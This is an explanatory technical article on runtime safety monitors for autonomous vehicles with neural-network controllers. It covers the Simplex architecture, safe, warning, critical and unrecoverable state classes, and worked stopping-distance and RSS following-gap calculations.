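# Runtime safety monitors for self-driving vehicles with learned controllers: warning states, critical states and interventions

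## Learned driving controllers and the monitors that watch them

A runtime safety monitor is a component of a self-driving vehicle that observes the vehicle and can override the driving software to prevent a collision. Engineers keep it separate from the learned controller it oversees, which is usually a neural network that sets steering, throttle and braking based on training rather than hand-written rules. The monitor's job is much smaller than the controller's, because it only has to detect a coming collision while the vehicle can still avoid it, and then carry out a simple manoeuvre, often braking, that avoids it. Engineers call the vehicle that carries both components the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from the traffic around it.

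### What the controller does, and why nobody can test it completely

Several times a second, a learned controller passes the latest sensor readings through its network, which outputs the vehicle's next move. In the most integrated designs, one model does the whole job. NVIDIA, which sells computers and driving software to car makers, defines such "end-to-end" driving in its safety report as a unified model that takes in sensor data and produces trajectories. A trajectory is a path with times attached, which ordinary control software then turns into steering and pedal commands. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, the model of the British company Wayve had to process tens of millions of numbers ten times a second, from seven or eight cameras plus radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Research controllers can be far smaller. Tsai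 and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, reused a pre-trained network that takes in a greyscale picture of a highway and picks one of five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down, or carry on.

Engineers cannot prove such a network safe in advance, first because they have no statement of correct behaviour to check it against. In *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (2024), Chris Urmson, who heads the self-driving truck company Aurora, gives the example of a lane change. Moving into an empty lane is easy, but in traffic the truck must judge whether to take a gap so small that it cuts into another driver's headway, and whether that driver's slight slowing means he is making room. Urmson argues that no simple set of logical statements captures the right answer. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*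 (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists the same missing specification among the problems of learned perception. It adds that engineers can hardly trace how a network reached its output, that the range of possible inputs is too large to validate, and that a network can return a wrong answer with high confidence. The network's own confidence score is therefore a poor warning signal for a monitor to use.

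Road testing is too slow to measure very rare failures. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at a probability of about one in a billion flight hours. Cars do not have to meet that figure, but it gives a sense of scale. A thousand test cars driving day and night would need about 114 years to log a billion hours, and any software update would put the earlier hours in doubt. Simulation is faster, but it covers only the situations that engineers, recorded drives or search programs put into it. The robotaxi company Zoox writes in an account of its methods, reprinted by CleanTechnica as *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), that a measure based on the likelihood and severity of crashes does not sufficiently cover rare collision-avoidance situations, so the company tests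 those separately.

A monitor lets engineers rest more of the safety argument on a component smaller than the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the monitor gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when they retrain the controller. They also warn that a monitor should add confidence to a controller that already deserves some, and that it introduces more parts that can fail, more testing, and more openings for an attacker.

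### The monitor's loop

In each cycle, the monitor receives the vehicle's state (its speed, the gap ahead and its position in the lane) and the controller's proposed action, then outputs the action that the vehicle will take. Hobbs and colleagues require this output first to keep the vehicle safe and, subject to that, to stay as close as possible to the proposed action. Most of the time the two actions are identical and the monitor has no effect on the drive.

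The monitor classifies the vehicle's state, in the simplest case as safe or unsafe and in finer schemes as safe, warning or critical. It can look the state up against a boundary that engineers computed beforehand, or it can simulate a few seconds ahead. Tsai and Hariri's monitor does the latter, predicting the vehicle's state under the proposed command at each of a fixed number of future steps. At every step it checks the distance to a collision, the time to collision and the margin to the road's edge against set minimums. It also checks whether the vehicle can still complete its route, which is peculiar to their design. The command goes through only if every predicted state passes. Otherwise, a fallback controller keeps the vehicle in its lane and slows it down.

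After intervening, a monitor has to return control to the learned controller. An unlatched monitor does so as soon as the state is safe again, while a latched one waits until some further condition is met, such as a fixed time, a completed manoeuvre or a human's approval. Suppose an unlatched monitor brakes at a gap of 20 metres and releases the brakes at 20.1. The controller, which had been closing the gap, speeds up again, and the car lurches between braking and accelerating. Control engineers call this chatter. Hobbs and colleagues mention worn actuators and abrupt interventions among its effects, and hysteresis, which means setting the release point well clear of the trigger point, among the remedies.

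One example from aviation is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which went into F-16 fighters in 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system predicted an impact, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its design is latched, meaning that it holds the manoeuvre until the flight path is clear of terrain. Although the controller it overrode was a human, a monitor of this kind does not depend on how the controller works internally, which makes it attractive for neural networks.

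### The Simplex architecture and its other names

Auto GCAS is an instance of the Simplex architecture, in which a switch hands control from an unverified high-performance controller to a simpler trusted one when safety is threatened. Hobbs and colleagues break it into a primary controller, a backup controller, a boundary monitor that detects imminent safety violations, and decision logic that sets the switch. However bad a learned primary controller's commands are, the vehicle stays safe provided that the monitor detects the danger in time, the switch works, and the backup can still rescue the vehicle from the state in which it takes over. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because even a perfect braking routine cannot stop a car that is two metres from a wall at motorway speed.

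Some engineers thoroughly verify the backup, the monitor and the logic in advance. Others do not assume that the backup has been verified, and have the onboard computer repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre as the vehicle moves. The vehicle then always has a recently computed escape trajectory that ends somewhere safe, and can switch to it at any moment. After the switch, a recovery controller handles the emergency and returns control as soon as it can, whereas a reversionary controller finishes the trip in place of the primary one, with lower performance but higher assurance.

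A strict Simplex system either passes the network's command unchanged or replaces it entirely. Related filters, which control theorists call active set invariance filters, adjust the command by degrees instead. If the network commands 60 per cent throttle and only 20 per cent is safe, the filter passes 20 per cent. This makes driving smoother but requires more complex mathematics.

Researchers in several fields have reinvented the basic idea under different names. Runtime assurance is the umbrella term in aerospace. In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and reward, the usual term is shield, and the shield often works during training as well as afterwards. Engineers in robotics and the car industry speak of a safety cage, or of a doer and a checker, where the doer proposes an action and the checker can veto it. Ferreira and colleagues add safety kernel, safety manager,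 safety bag and emergency layer. These terms are not exact synonyms. For example, a checker that can only veto still needs another component to bring the car to a stop. But a reader can expect any of them to refer to a design in which a simple part can overrule a capable part that nobody fully trusts.

### Monitoring the state and monitoring the inputs

A monitor that compares the gap ahead with the braking distance needs a measurement of that gap. Ferreira and colleagues note that traditional monitors often take this measurement for granted. They give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser sensor detects that something is there but cannot tell which it is, and stopping for everything would make the car nearly unusable. The designer therefore turns to cameras, which need a neural network to interpret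 their images, so the monitor ends up relying on the same kind of component it was meant to guard against.

This has led to a second kind of monitor, which estimates whether the current camera image resembles the network's training images, rather than checking gaps or speeds. This task is known as out-of-distribution detection. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in view of a network trained on Cityscapes, a public collection of labelled street scenes. Cityscapes has no category for dogs, so the network cannot label the dog correctly. Smaller changes may also cause trouble, as when a pedestrian detector trained in summer is used on people wearing winter coats.

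An unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous, however. An oddly painted van parked on the far side of a wide road may be new to the network but pose no threat, and a network can also misread an ordinary street. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue for judging input monitors by how well they catch wrong predictions rather than unusual images. Even a good input monitor's alarm gives only a reason to distrust the network and doesn't indicate whether to brake. A state monitor does indicate this, but only as well as its measurements allow. If the perception system overlooks a cyclist, a monitor that relies on the same system will classify the state as safe. Warning and critical states are classes used by state monitors, so identifying them also depends on those measurements.

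### False alarms and missed hazards

Either sort of monitor can make two kinds of error. In a false alarm (a Type I error), it intervenes when no collision was coming. In a missed hazard (a Type II error), which Hobbs and colleagues call a missed detection, it does nothing when a collision is coming. For a given quality of measurement, reducing one kind of error increases the other. For example, a monitor that brakes at a larger gap misses fewer hazards but raises more false alarms.

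The right balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends on the harm each would do. A lift door that reopens for no reason wastes a few seconds, so lift designers accept false alarms to keep doors from closing on people. Auto GCAS developers, whose system automatically pulls an aircraft up to avoid hitting the ground, gave priority to avoiding false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, the developers had pilots fly at the ground from various angles and start the recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, they decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

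Keeping false alarms rare enough in road vehicles is harder than it looks, because a monitor makes so many decisions. At ten cycles a second, a false-alarm rate of one in a million cycles means one needless intervention in about 28 hours of driving. With a thousand cars driving at once, it means 36 an hour.

### CARLA and highway-env

Counting these errors on a real road is difficult because once a monitor has braked, nobody can observe whether a collision would have followed. In a simulator, the experimenter can run the same scene again with the monitor switched off. Two open-source simulators recur in this research. CARLA renders city streets in three dimensions, with traffic, pedestrians and weather, and generates the camera and lidar data that a real car would receive, so it can test perception and control together. The much simpler highway-env draws vehicles as rectangles on a flat road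 and usually offers the controller the five actions described above, which lets a researcher run large numbers of short drives on an ordinary computer. It typically supplies positions and speeds without error, so good results there show only that a monitor's decision rule works when the measurements are right. The same limit applies to CARLA results when experimenters read exact positions from the simulator.

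### Safety layers in deployed vehicles

Among companies with vehicles on the road or close to it in late 2026, NVIDIA comes nearest to describing a rule-based layer beside a learned planner. NVIDIA says that in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end AI stack does the core driving while a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. In this industry, "classical" generally means hand-engineered. The CLA's system is Level 2, so a human driver must supervise it throughout. NVIDIA describes the same pairing for a Mercedes S-Class meant to drive itself without supervision under set conditions, according to eeNews Europe's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA launch autonomous S-Class*. At a September 2026 trade event covered in Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), NVIDIA's Matt Cragun said that each stack generates its own trajectory and an arbitration layer evaluates both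 and selects one in real time, so the classical stack appears to plan the driving as well as check the learned stack.

Waymo and Zoox both report a separate check on the planned trajectory, but neither presents it as purely rule-based. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an onboard validation layer that verifies the trajectories Waymo's generative model produces. The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer tests every proposal against physical limits and traffic laws, and calls the layer "AI-based". That departs from the Simplex argument, which relies on a checker simple enough to verify. Zoox says that its collision-checking layer uses its own perception and algorithms and can intervene, which would help if the main system overlooked a cyclist. A Zoox job notice, *Manager, Perception Algorithms*,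 mentions a mix of geometric methods and deep learning. These are the companies' own descriptions, and Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that Zoox's published safety case is not an independent certification. Urmson writes that Aurora instead encodes hard rules, such as stopping at red lights, as invariants of the driving system itself, and leaves the rest of the driving to what the system learns from expert drivers.

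## Safe, warning, critical and unrecoverable states

A state monitor acts on classes of states, so its designers must define the boundaries between them. SMOF, the Safety MOnitoring Framework, is a carefully worked-out scheme from robotics with three classes. LAAS-CNRS, a public research laboratory in Toulouse, developed it as a method with supporting software for writing a monitor's rules. Cars at speed need finer classes, because a car that has just come within braking range is much better off than one that is already too close to stop.

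### SMOF's partition

Designers who use SMOF start from a list of hazards and turn each into a safety invariant, a condition on measurable quantities that must always hold. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking* (Machin, Dufossé and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a robot that must never exceed 3 m/s. SMOF treats any state that violates the invariant as catastrophic, with immediate and irreversible damage. The designers then choose a threshold short of the limit, such as 2 m/s. States below the threshold are safe, and the monitor does not restrict the robot in them. States between the threshold and the limit form the margin and are called warning states, and the monitor intervenes only in these.

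Machin and colleagues define the warning states so that every path from a safe state to a catastrophic one passes through a warning state. If a path bypassed the warning states, the robot could do harm before the monitor had any reason to act, however good its brakes were. Designers then only have to find, for each warning state, an intervention that blocks every step from there to a catastrophic state. Machin and colleagues make no restrictive assumption about the main controller, and their model includes every physically possible movement.

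The path property depends on continuity. SMOF divides each quantity into intervals, and a designer normally adds the constraint that a value can only stay in its interval or move to a neighbouring one. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis that extended the framework, describes this as the most common constraint in such models. It holds for speed, since a robot cannot get from 1 m/s to 3 m/s without passing through 2 m/s. However, a real monitor checks the speed only once per cycle, and a step in SMOF's model has no fixed duration. The margin therefore has to be wide enough that the robot cannot cross it between a check and the moment the brakes take effect. Masson leaves its width to a worst-case analysis of the machine's dynamics and the monitor's detection and reaction time. A robot that gains 2 m/s every second would cross a margin of 1 m/s in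 half a second, so the monitor would have to detect and stop the acceleration within that time.

### Quantities that leave no room for a margin

A margin needs values between "fine" and "catastrophic", and some quantities have none. Machin and colleagues describe a mobile robot that must not extend its arm when driving at or above a certain speed. Speed can be divided into low, nearly too high and too high, but the arm's position can be detected only as folded or extended. Three speed intervals and two arm positions make six states: one catastrophic, three warning and two safe. In one warning state, the robot is driving fast with its arm folded, so a single change, extending the arm, would be catastrophic. Braking takes time, so the monitor locks the arm instead, and Machin and colleagues assume the lock works immediately.

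*Définition de règles de sécurité-innocuité vérifiables en ligne pour des systèmes autonomes* (Mekki-Mokhtar, Blanquart and colleagues, 2011) describes what designers can do when the measured values allow no margin. If the system can break the condition briefly without harm, they can use a margin of time. Otherwise they have to leave the condition to another device, such as an interlock, or reconsider the machine's specification, design or use. A later paper from the same line of work, *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems*, gives the conditions under which a margin exists and illustrates them on a robotic walking frame.

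A car monitor would have the same problem if its sensors could detect only whether the lane ahead was occupied or free. The designers would have to measure distance rather than add a margin of time, because even a brief collision causes harm.

### Splitting the margin in two

In SMOF, a car 50 metres from a wall and a car 2 metres from it can both be in a warning state at the same speed, although braking can stop only the first in time. Masson's model therefore counts braking as effective only when the machine has just crossed the threshold, because a machine that has spent longer in the margin may be very close to the limit. This works for a monitor that always brakes on entering the margin, but not for one that should respond mildly at first and firmly later. Slides by Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, list "multi-margins" among the directions for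 further work.

The margin can naturally be divided at the point where waiting becomes dangerous. Let V be the set of states from which at least one of the monitor's available interventions, begun now, would avoid a collision despite the delay before it takes effect. A state outside V is unrecoverable, even if no collision has happened yet. A state in V is critical if the learned controller could take the vehicle out of V within one monitor cycle. Any other state of V in the margin is a warning state, because an intervention would still succeed if the monitor waited one more cycle. The remaining states, which lie outside the margin, are safe.

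In symbols, let R(x) be the set of states the vehicle could be in one cycle after state x, whatever the controller commands in the meantime. Then:

- x is unrecoverable if x ∉ V
- x is critical if x ∈ V and R(x) ⊄ V
- x is a warning state if x ∈ V, x lies in the margin and R(x) ⊆ V

A vehicle becomes unrecoverable only by leaving V. At the monitor's last check before that happens, the vehicle is still in V but less than one cycle from leaving it, so its state is critical. A monitor that intervenes successfully in every critical state will therefore never let the vehicle become unrecoverable, as long as R(x) includes everything that can happen in a cycle. The warning class doesn't strengthen this guarantee, but it gives the monitor time for gentler responses, such as easing off the throttle. Designers still have to set the outer edge of the margin far enough out to include all the critical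 states, and a rule that does so at one speed may fail at another.

They also have to decide what counts as a collision. Masson's case study of an airport robot treats contact as catastrophic only if the robot is moving, because an operator may walk up and touch it while it is stationary. The study also assumes that the robot is not to blame if it is hit from behind. If a car monitor makes the same assumption, V contains states in which hard braking avoids the obstacle ahead but causes the lorry behind to hit the car.

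### An obstacle ahead at 20 m/s

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its monitor can do nothing but brake. The brakes slow the car at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Between the monitor's measurement and the moment the brakes bite, 0.2 seconds pass, during which the car keeps its speed. The distance it needs is

20 × 0.2 + 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 4 + 25 = 29 metres.

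The monitor must therefore trigger the brakes by the time the gap reaches 29 metres, and V contains every gap of at least 29 metres. If the monitor checks the state ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks. At a steady speed, it could leave V before the next check from any gap below 31 metres. If the controller accelerated at 3 m/s² instead, the car could leave V from just under 31.8 metres, because it would be both closer and moving faster by the next check. Since the definition allows for any command, the critical states run from 29 to 31.8 metres.

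The designers choose the outer edge of the margin. One reasonable choice is the gap from which braking at half strength, 4 m/s², would still stop the car in time, which is 4 + 50 = 54 metres. The table classifies five gaps and gives the result of full braking from each, assuming the car holds 20 m/s until the monitor acts.

| Gap | Class | Monitor brakes now | Monitor brakes one cycle later |
|---|---|---|---|
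| 80 m | Safe | Stops 51 m short | Stops 49 m short |
| 45 m | Warning | Stops 16 m short | Stops 14 m short |
| 30 m | Critical | Stops 1 m short | Hits at 4 m/s |
| 27 m | Unrecoverable | Hits at 5.7 m/s | Hits at 8 m/s |
| 10 m | Unrecoverable | Hits at 17.4 m/s | Hits at 18.3 m/s |

The critical band is less than 3 metres deep, and the car crosses it in about a seventh of a second. The car takes just over a second to cross the warning band.

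These boundaries move when the monitor or the road changes. If the delay grew from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, the car would need 35 metres to stop, and the state at 30 metres would be unrecoverable. On a road slippery enough to halve the braking, the car would need 54 metres, so the state at 45 metres would change from warning to unrecoverable at the same speed. The classes also depend on correct measurements. Machin and colleagues assume perfect sensors and rely on redundancy and verification to justify this assumption. A monitor that overestimated the gap by 2 metres would read 28 metres as 30 and wrongly indicate that the car could still stop.

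### Unrecoverable and inevitable

At 27 metres, the monitor in the example cannot prevent a collision, although the collision is still physically avoidable. Braking takes only 25 metres, so if the brakes took effect immediately, the car would stop 2 metres short of the obstacle. The car might also be able to steer round it if the next lane were empty. *Inevitable collision states*, the paper that introduced the stronger concept of that name, defines such a state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows. Every inevitable collision state is unrecoverable, but a state can be unrecoverable merely because the monitor is slow or has few interventions. The state at 10 metres is probably an inevitable collision state if the obstacle is another car directly ahead. Half a second remains, and even if the tyres pushed the car sideways at 8 m/s², it would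 move only a metre in that time.

Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, uses a point moving along a line to show what a vehicle must consider to stay out of such states. It must consider its own dynamics, because stopping from speed v at a maximum deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a. It must also consider how other objects will move. If an obstacle approaches at speed w, the vehicle has to stop and then reverse until it matches the obstacle's speed, which requires an initial gap of (v + w)²/2a. With both speeds at 10 m/s and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the forbidden stretch grows from 6.25 metres for a stationary obstacle to 25 metres for the approaching one.

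Fraichard's remaining criterion concerns how far ahead the vehicle looks. In the example, the car covers 20 metres of a 27-metre gap in the next second, so a monitor that simulated only that second would classify the state as collision-free. If nothing else moves, Fraichard accepts a horizon equal to the stopping time, which is 2.7 seconds here, including the delay. If other objects are moving, no finite horizon is long enough in general, because a collision that is already unavoidable may lie arbitrarily far in the future.

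Fraichard then examined the collision-avoidance methods of several museum tour-guide robots and a robotic wheelchair. Each method violated at least one of the criteria, yet the machines had worked in crowds without noticeable collisions. Fraichard conjectured that the people had avoided the machines. Fraichard did not test this, but the same could plausibly happen in traffic, where other drivers brake and swerve. Judging whether a collision is inevitable therefore requires predicting what everyone else will do.

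The distinction also matters legally. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) describes two mistakes that an automated vehicle can make close to a collision. It can wrongly judge the collision unavoidable and prepare for impact while there is still room to escape, or it can fail to recognise an unavoidable collision and prepare too late. The paper connects these mistakes with a 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act, which requires a highly automated vehicle to have an accident-prevention system designed to avoid and reduce damage, and to put human life first when some damage is unavoidable. A monitor that can only brake can establish that its braking will not prevent a collision, but not that the collision is unavoidable. It should still brake, because braking at 27 metres cuts the impact speed from 20 m/s to 5.7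 m/s and removes 92 per cent of the kinetic energy.

### The same words with other boundaries

Papers define these states differently, and "safe" is the term most likely to mislead. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) divides the state space into safe, irrecoverable and unsafe regions. Humans define the unsafe region, which might be a kerb or an obstacle. A state is irrecoverable if it is not yet unsafe but will become so whatever the vehicle does. A state is safe if some action leads to another safe state, so the vehicle can stay in the safe region indefinitely by choosing such actions.

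Safe in this sense covers the safe, warning and critical classes together. The car 30 metres from the obstacle is therefore safe, though the monitor has only a twentieth of a second left to trigger the brakes. If the brakes worked without delay, even the car at 27 metres would be safe. The irrecoverable region is closer to the inevitable collision states than to the unrecoverable class, because it depends on every action open to the vehicle rather than on a short list of interventions. Sue and colleagues illustrate an irrecoverable state with a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the kerb. That state is irrecoverable only if the car is heading for the kerb, since cars often drive alongside one at that distance. The state therefore has to include direction as well as distance.

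The filter of Sue and colleagues assigns each proposed action a learned score and replaces actions that score at or below a threshold. In theory, the threshold marks the edge of the safe region, and the filter acts only when the vehicle is about to leave it. This resembles intervening in critical states, except that the filter evaluates the action the controller has proposed rather than the worst action it could propose. If the controller is already braking hard at 30 metres, the filter does not need to intervene. Because learned scores are imperfect, Sue and colleagues raise the threshold above its theoretical value, which in effect creates a margin.

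The terms differ again for medical devices. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) places a "possibly hazardous" region between the safe and hazardous regions. In it, the system will become hazardous without a corrective control action, and at least one such action can still return it to safety. This region is narrower than SMOF's warning class, which requires only that a catastrophe be possible. Neither scheme has a separate class for an unrecoverable system that has not yet caused harm.

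### Short gaps, long gaps and time to collision

A car pulling into a parking space at 1.4 m/s, a walking pace, is in a safe state if it is 2 metres from a wall, because with the brakes and delay of the earlier example it needs 0.4 metres to stop. A car doing 40 m/s (144 km/h) on a motorway needs 108 metres, 8 during the delay and 100 while braking. If it is 100 metres from a stationary queue, its state is already unrecoverable by braking.

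Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, also sorts these cases incorrectly. The parking car would reach the wall in 1.4 seconds and the motorway car the queue in 2.5 seconds, so a monitor with a single time limit would intervene first in the harmless case. A fixed limit does not account for the longer time needed to stop at higher speeds.

The margin chosen earlier is too small at walking pace. Half-strength braking would stop the car in about 0.53 metres, so the margin would begin there. But if the controller accelerated for one cycle at 3 m/s², the car could leave V from as far away as 0.68 metres. Some critical states would therefore lie outside the margin, and the monitor would treat them as safe. Adding a fixed metre to the margin solves the problem at low speed and makes little difference at high speed.

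Some vehicles have to work inside the warning zone. Masson's airport robot measured the brightness of runway lamps by passing a sensor over them, so it had to come close enough to a lamp to hit it. A rule that stopped the robot whenever an obstacle entered the warning zone was safe, but it made the measurements impossible. Parking a car poses a similar problem. A monitor therefore cannot always respond to a warning state by making the vehicle leave it. Sometimes it should only keep the vehicle from getting closer to the obstacle.

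### A car that cuts in

The ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s with 80 metres of clear road ahead when a car doing 15 m/s moves into its lane, 12 metres in front. The gap to the vehicle ahead jumps from 80 metres to 12 because it is now measured to a different vehicle. SMOF's continuity constraint therefore does not hold for the gap, and the state can skip the warning class.

How the monitor classifies the ego vehicle's state depends on what it assumes about the other car. If the other car keeps its speed, the ego vehicle has to lose only 5 m/s, which takes less than 3 metres, so it is safe at 12 metres. If the other car might brake at 8 m/s² immediately, the ego vehicle needs about 15 metres, and its state is unrecoverable by braking. A monitor that always assumes the worst case will often classify a state as unrecoverable when there is little danger.

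Designers can restore continuity by tracking a quantity that changes gradually, such as a car's sideways position. A lane change takes several seconds, so a car moves only a small distance sideways in a tenth of a second. Masson's model of the airport robot records an obstacle's position in two directions, with a continuity constraint on each, so an obstacle coming from the side has to cross a warning zone there. This was easy to handle for the robot because other vehicles had to stay off the runway while it worked, and Masson had to allow only for pedestrians moving at about 5 km/h. On a motorway there is nearly always a car alongside, and if the monitor braked for each one, the ego vehicle could hardly keep up with traffic.

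Tracking does not help when the other road user is hidden. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead, a car at 50 km/h can barely stop in time, but at 72 km/h the state is already unrecoverable by braking at the first measurement. The monitor can prevent this only by treating the hidden space as occupied and limiting the speed beforehand.

### The amber light

*Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) describes a case long known to traffic engineers, in which a car approaching an amber light can neither stop safely before the line nor clear the junction in time. The paper defines this case using two distances from the stop line. The stopping distance is the shortest in which the car can stop safely, and the clearing distance is the longest from which it can clear the junction before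 the amber phase ends. A car between the two distances is in the dilemma zone if the stopping distance is longer, and in the option zone, where it can either stop or clear the junction, if the clearing distance is longer.

Suppose the light turns amber for 3 seconds as a car approaches at 20 m/s, and the car has to travel 20 metres past the stop line to clear the junction. It can clear the junction in time if it is 40 metres or less from the line when the light changes. With braking at 4 m/s² it needs 54 metres to stop, so the dilemma zone runs from 40 to 54 metres. With full braking at 8 m/s² it needs only 29 metres, and the dilemma zone is replaced by an option zone between 29 and 40 metres. A car 47 metres from the line is therefore unrecoverable for a monitor that brakes gently but recoverable for one that brakes hard, at least on a dry road. Here "unrecoverable" means that the car will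 be in the junction on red, which is dangerous but does not make a collision certain.

A change of light, like a cut-in, changes the car's state abruptly. At 47 metres, the car is in no difficulty while the light is green, but it is in the dilemma zone as soon as the light turns amber. The green light gives no warning of the change, so the monitor can only prepare by considering distance and speed while the light is still green. A simpler remedy is to set the amber phase to 3.7 seconds, which would eliminate this particular dilemma zone. Aniculaesei and Elhajji tested a monitor for such decisions in a simulator. It detected the relevant light from up to 76 metres away and reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds, and their system broke no traffic-light rules at 30, 50 or 70 km/h.

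The amber light also shows that V can be too small if it counts only active interventions. A car 20 metres from the line when the light changes cannot stop before it, so its state is unrecoverable if braking is the only response counted. Yet the car can cross safely by keeping its speed. If the monitor braked, the car would stop 9 metres beyond the line, in the middle of the junction. For this hazard, leaving the controller alone must count as a response, provided that the monitor can ensure that the controller carries on.

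## Computing the boundaries from vehicle physics

The 29-metre stopping distance in the earlier example came from a model of motion, a set of equations that predicts where a vehicle will be from its position, its speed and the commands it receives. To derive a boundary from such a model, a designer writes down how the ego vehicle moves and what other road users might do, then solves for the states from which the intervention only just succeeds. This is easy for a stationary obstacle, but a car ahead may brake at any moment, so the boundary depends on how hard the designer assumes it will brake.

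### Time to collision

Time to collision is based on the simplest model of motion, in which both vehicles keep their present speeds. It ranked the parking car and the motorway car in the wrong order, and it is even more misleading when two cars travel close together at equal speed. If both are doing 30 m/s (108 km/h) with 5 metres between them, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, so a monitor that used only this measure would classify the state as safe.

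Now the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle takes half a second to respond, by then the gap has shrunk to 4 metres and is closing at 4 m/s, so the time to collision has dropped from infinity to one second. Even if the ego vehicle then brakes just as hard, the closing speed stays at 4 m/s and the vehicles collide a second later. Time to collision is calculated as if both vehicles keep their current speeds, so it leaves out braking that has not started yet, which a following distance has to allow for.

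### The RSS following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that makes this allowance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it at the driving-technology company Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes it as more a way of breaking safety down into checkable conditions than a way of driving.

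The rule for following another car starts from a bad moment. The front car, travelling at v_f, brakes at up to b_f until it stops. The ego vehicle, travelling at v_r, happens to be accelerating at a, continues to do so for a response time ρ, and then brakes at b_r or harder until it stops too. The smallest gap that prevents a collision is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f),

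taken as zero if the result is negative. The terms have the following meanings:

- v_r·ρ is the distance the ego vehicle covers during the response time at its original speed.
- ½·a·ρ² is the extra distance it covers because it is speeding up.
- (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_r) is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then.
- v_f²/(2·b_f) is the distance the front car covers before it stops. This is subtracted because the ego vehicle can use that stretch of road as well.

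Take an ego vehicle at 20 m/s behind a car at 15 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s², b_r = 6 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The terms are 10, 0.375, 38.52 and 14.06 metres, so

d = 10 + 0.375 + 38.52 − 14.06 ≈ 34.8 metres.

Under RSS, any shorter gap is dangerous, and the ego vehicle must brake, once the response time has passed, until the gap is safe again. If ρ includes one monitor cycle as well as the delay before the brakes take effect, a gap below d means the state is critical or already unrecoverable. RSS has no separate warning class, but a designer can add one by recomputing d with gentler braking. With b_r = 4 m/s², the outer edge of the warning margin would be at 54.1 metres.

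The rule can serve as the switching condition in a Simplex architecture. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a version in which the switch transfers control to a backup when the gap becomes too short. The backup carries out the required braking, and the main controller regains control only when the gap satisfies the rule by a margin. Such checks are also fast. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) reports an average response of 4.67 milliseconds per event for a monitor guarding an adaptive cruise control system whose main controller was assumed to be faulty.

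### How the assumed braking moves the boundary

In the example, the response time and speeds are fairly easy to establish, but the two braking rates are harder. The table shows how the required gap changes with the braking rates when the other values stay fixed.

| Ego braking, b_r | Front car braking, b_f | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 25.2 m |
| 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 30.1 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 34.8 m |
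| 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 37.6 m |
| 6 m/s² | No limit | 48.9 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 54.1 m |
| 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 59.3 m |

At these speeds, the ego vehicle's brakes matter more than the front car's. The earlier cut-in example had the same speeds, 15 m/s for the front car and 20 m/s for the ego vehicle, but needed a gap of only about 15 metres because it assumed a shorter delay, harder braking and no acceleration. The same two cars can therefore be on either side of the boundary, depending on the chosen parameters.

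Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, computed the gap for two cars at 25 m/s over a wide range of conditions. It was 1.4 metres when the ego vehicle had excellent brakes and the front car very poor ones, and 727 metres when the ego vehicle was on ice and the front car could brake at more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²). They also explain that a monitor cannot simply look up the cars' braking rates, because the front car may have better tyres than its maker fitted and the ego vehicle's brakes may be hot, worn or wet. The road surface may also differ between the two, as when the front car brakes on a cleared track through snow while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, is on ice.

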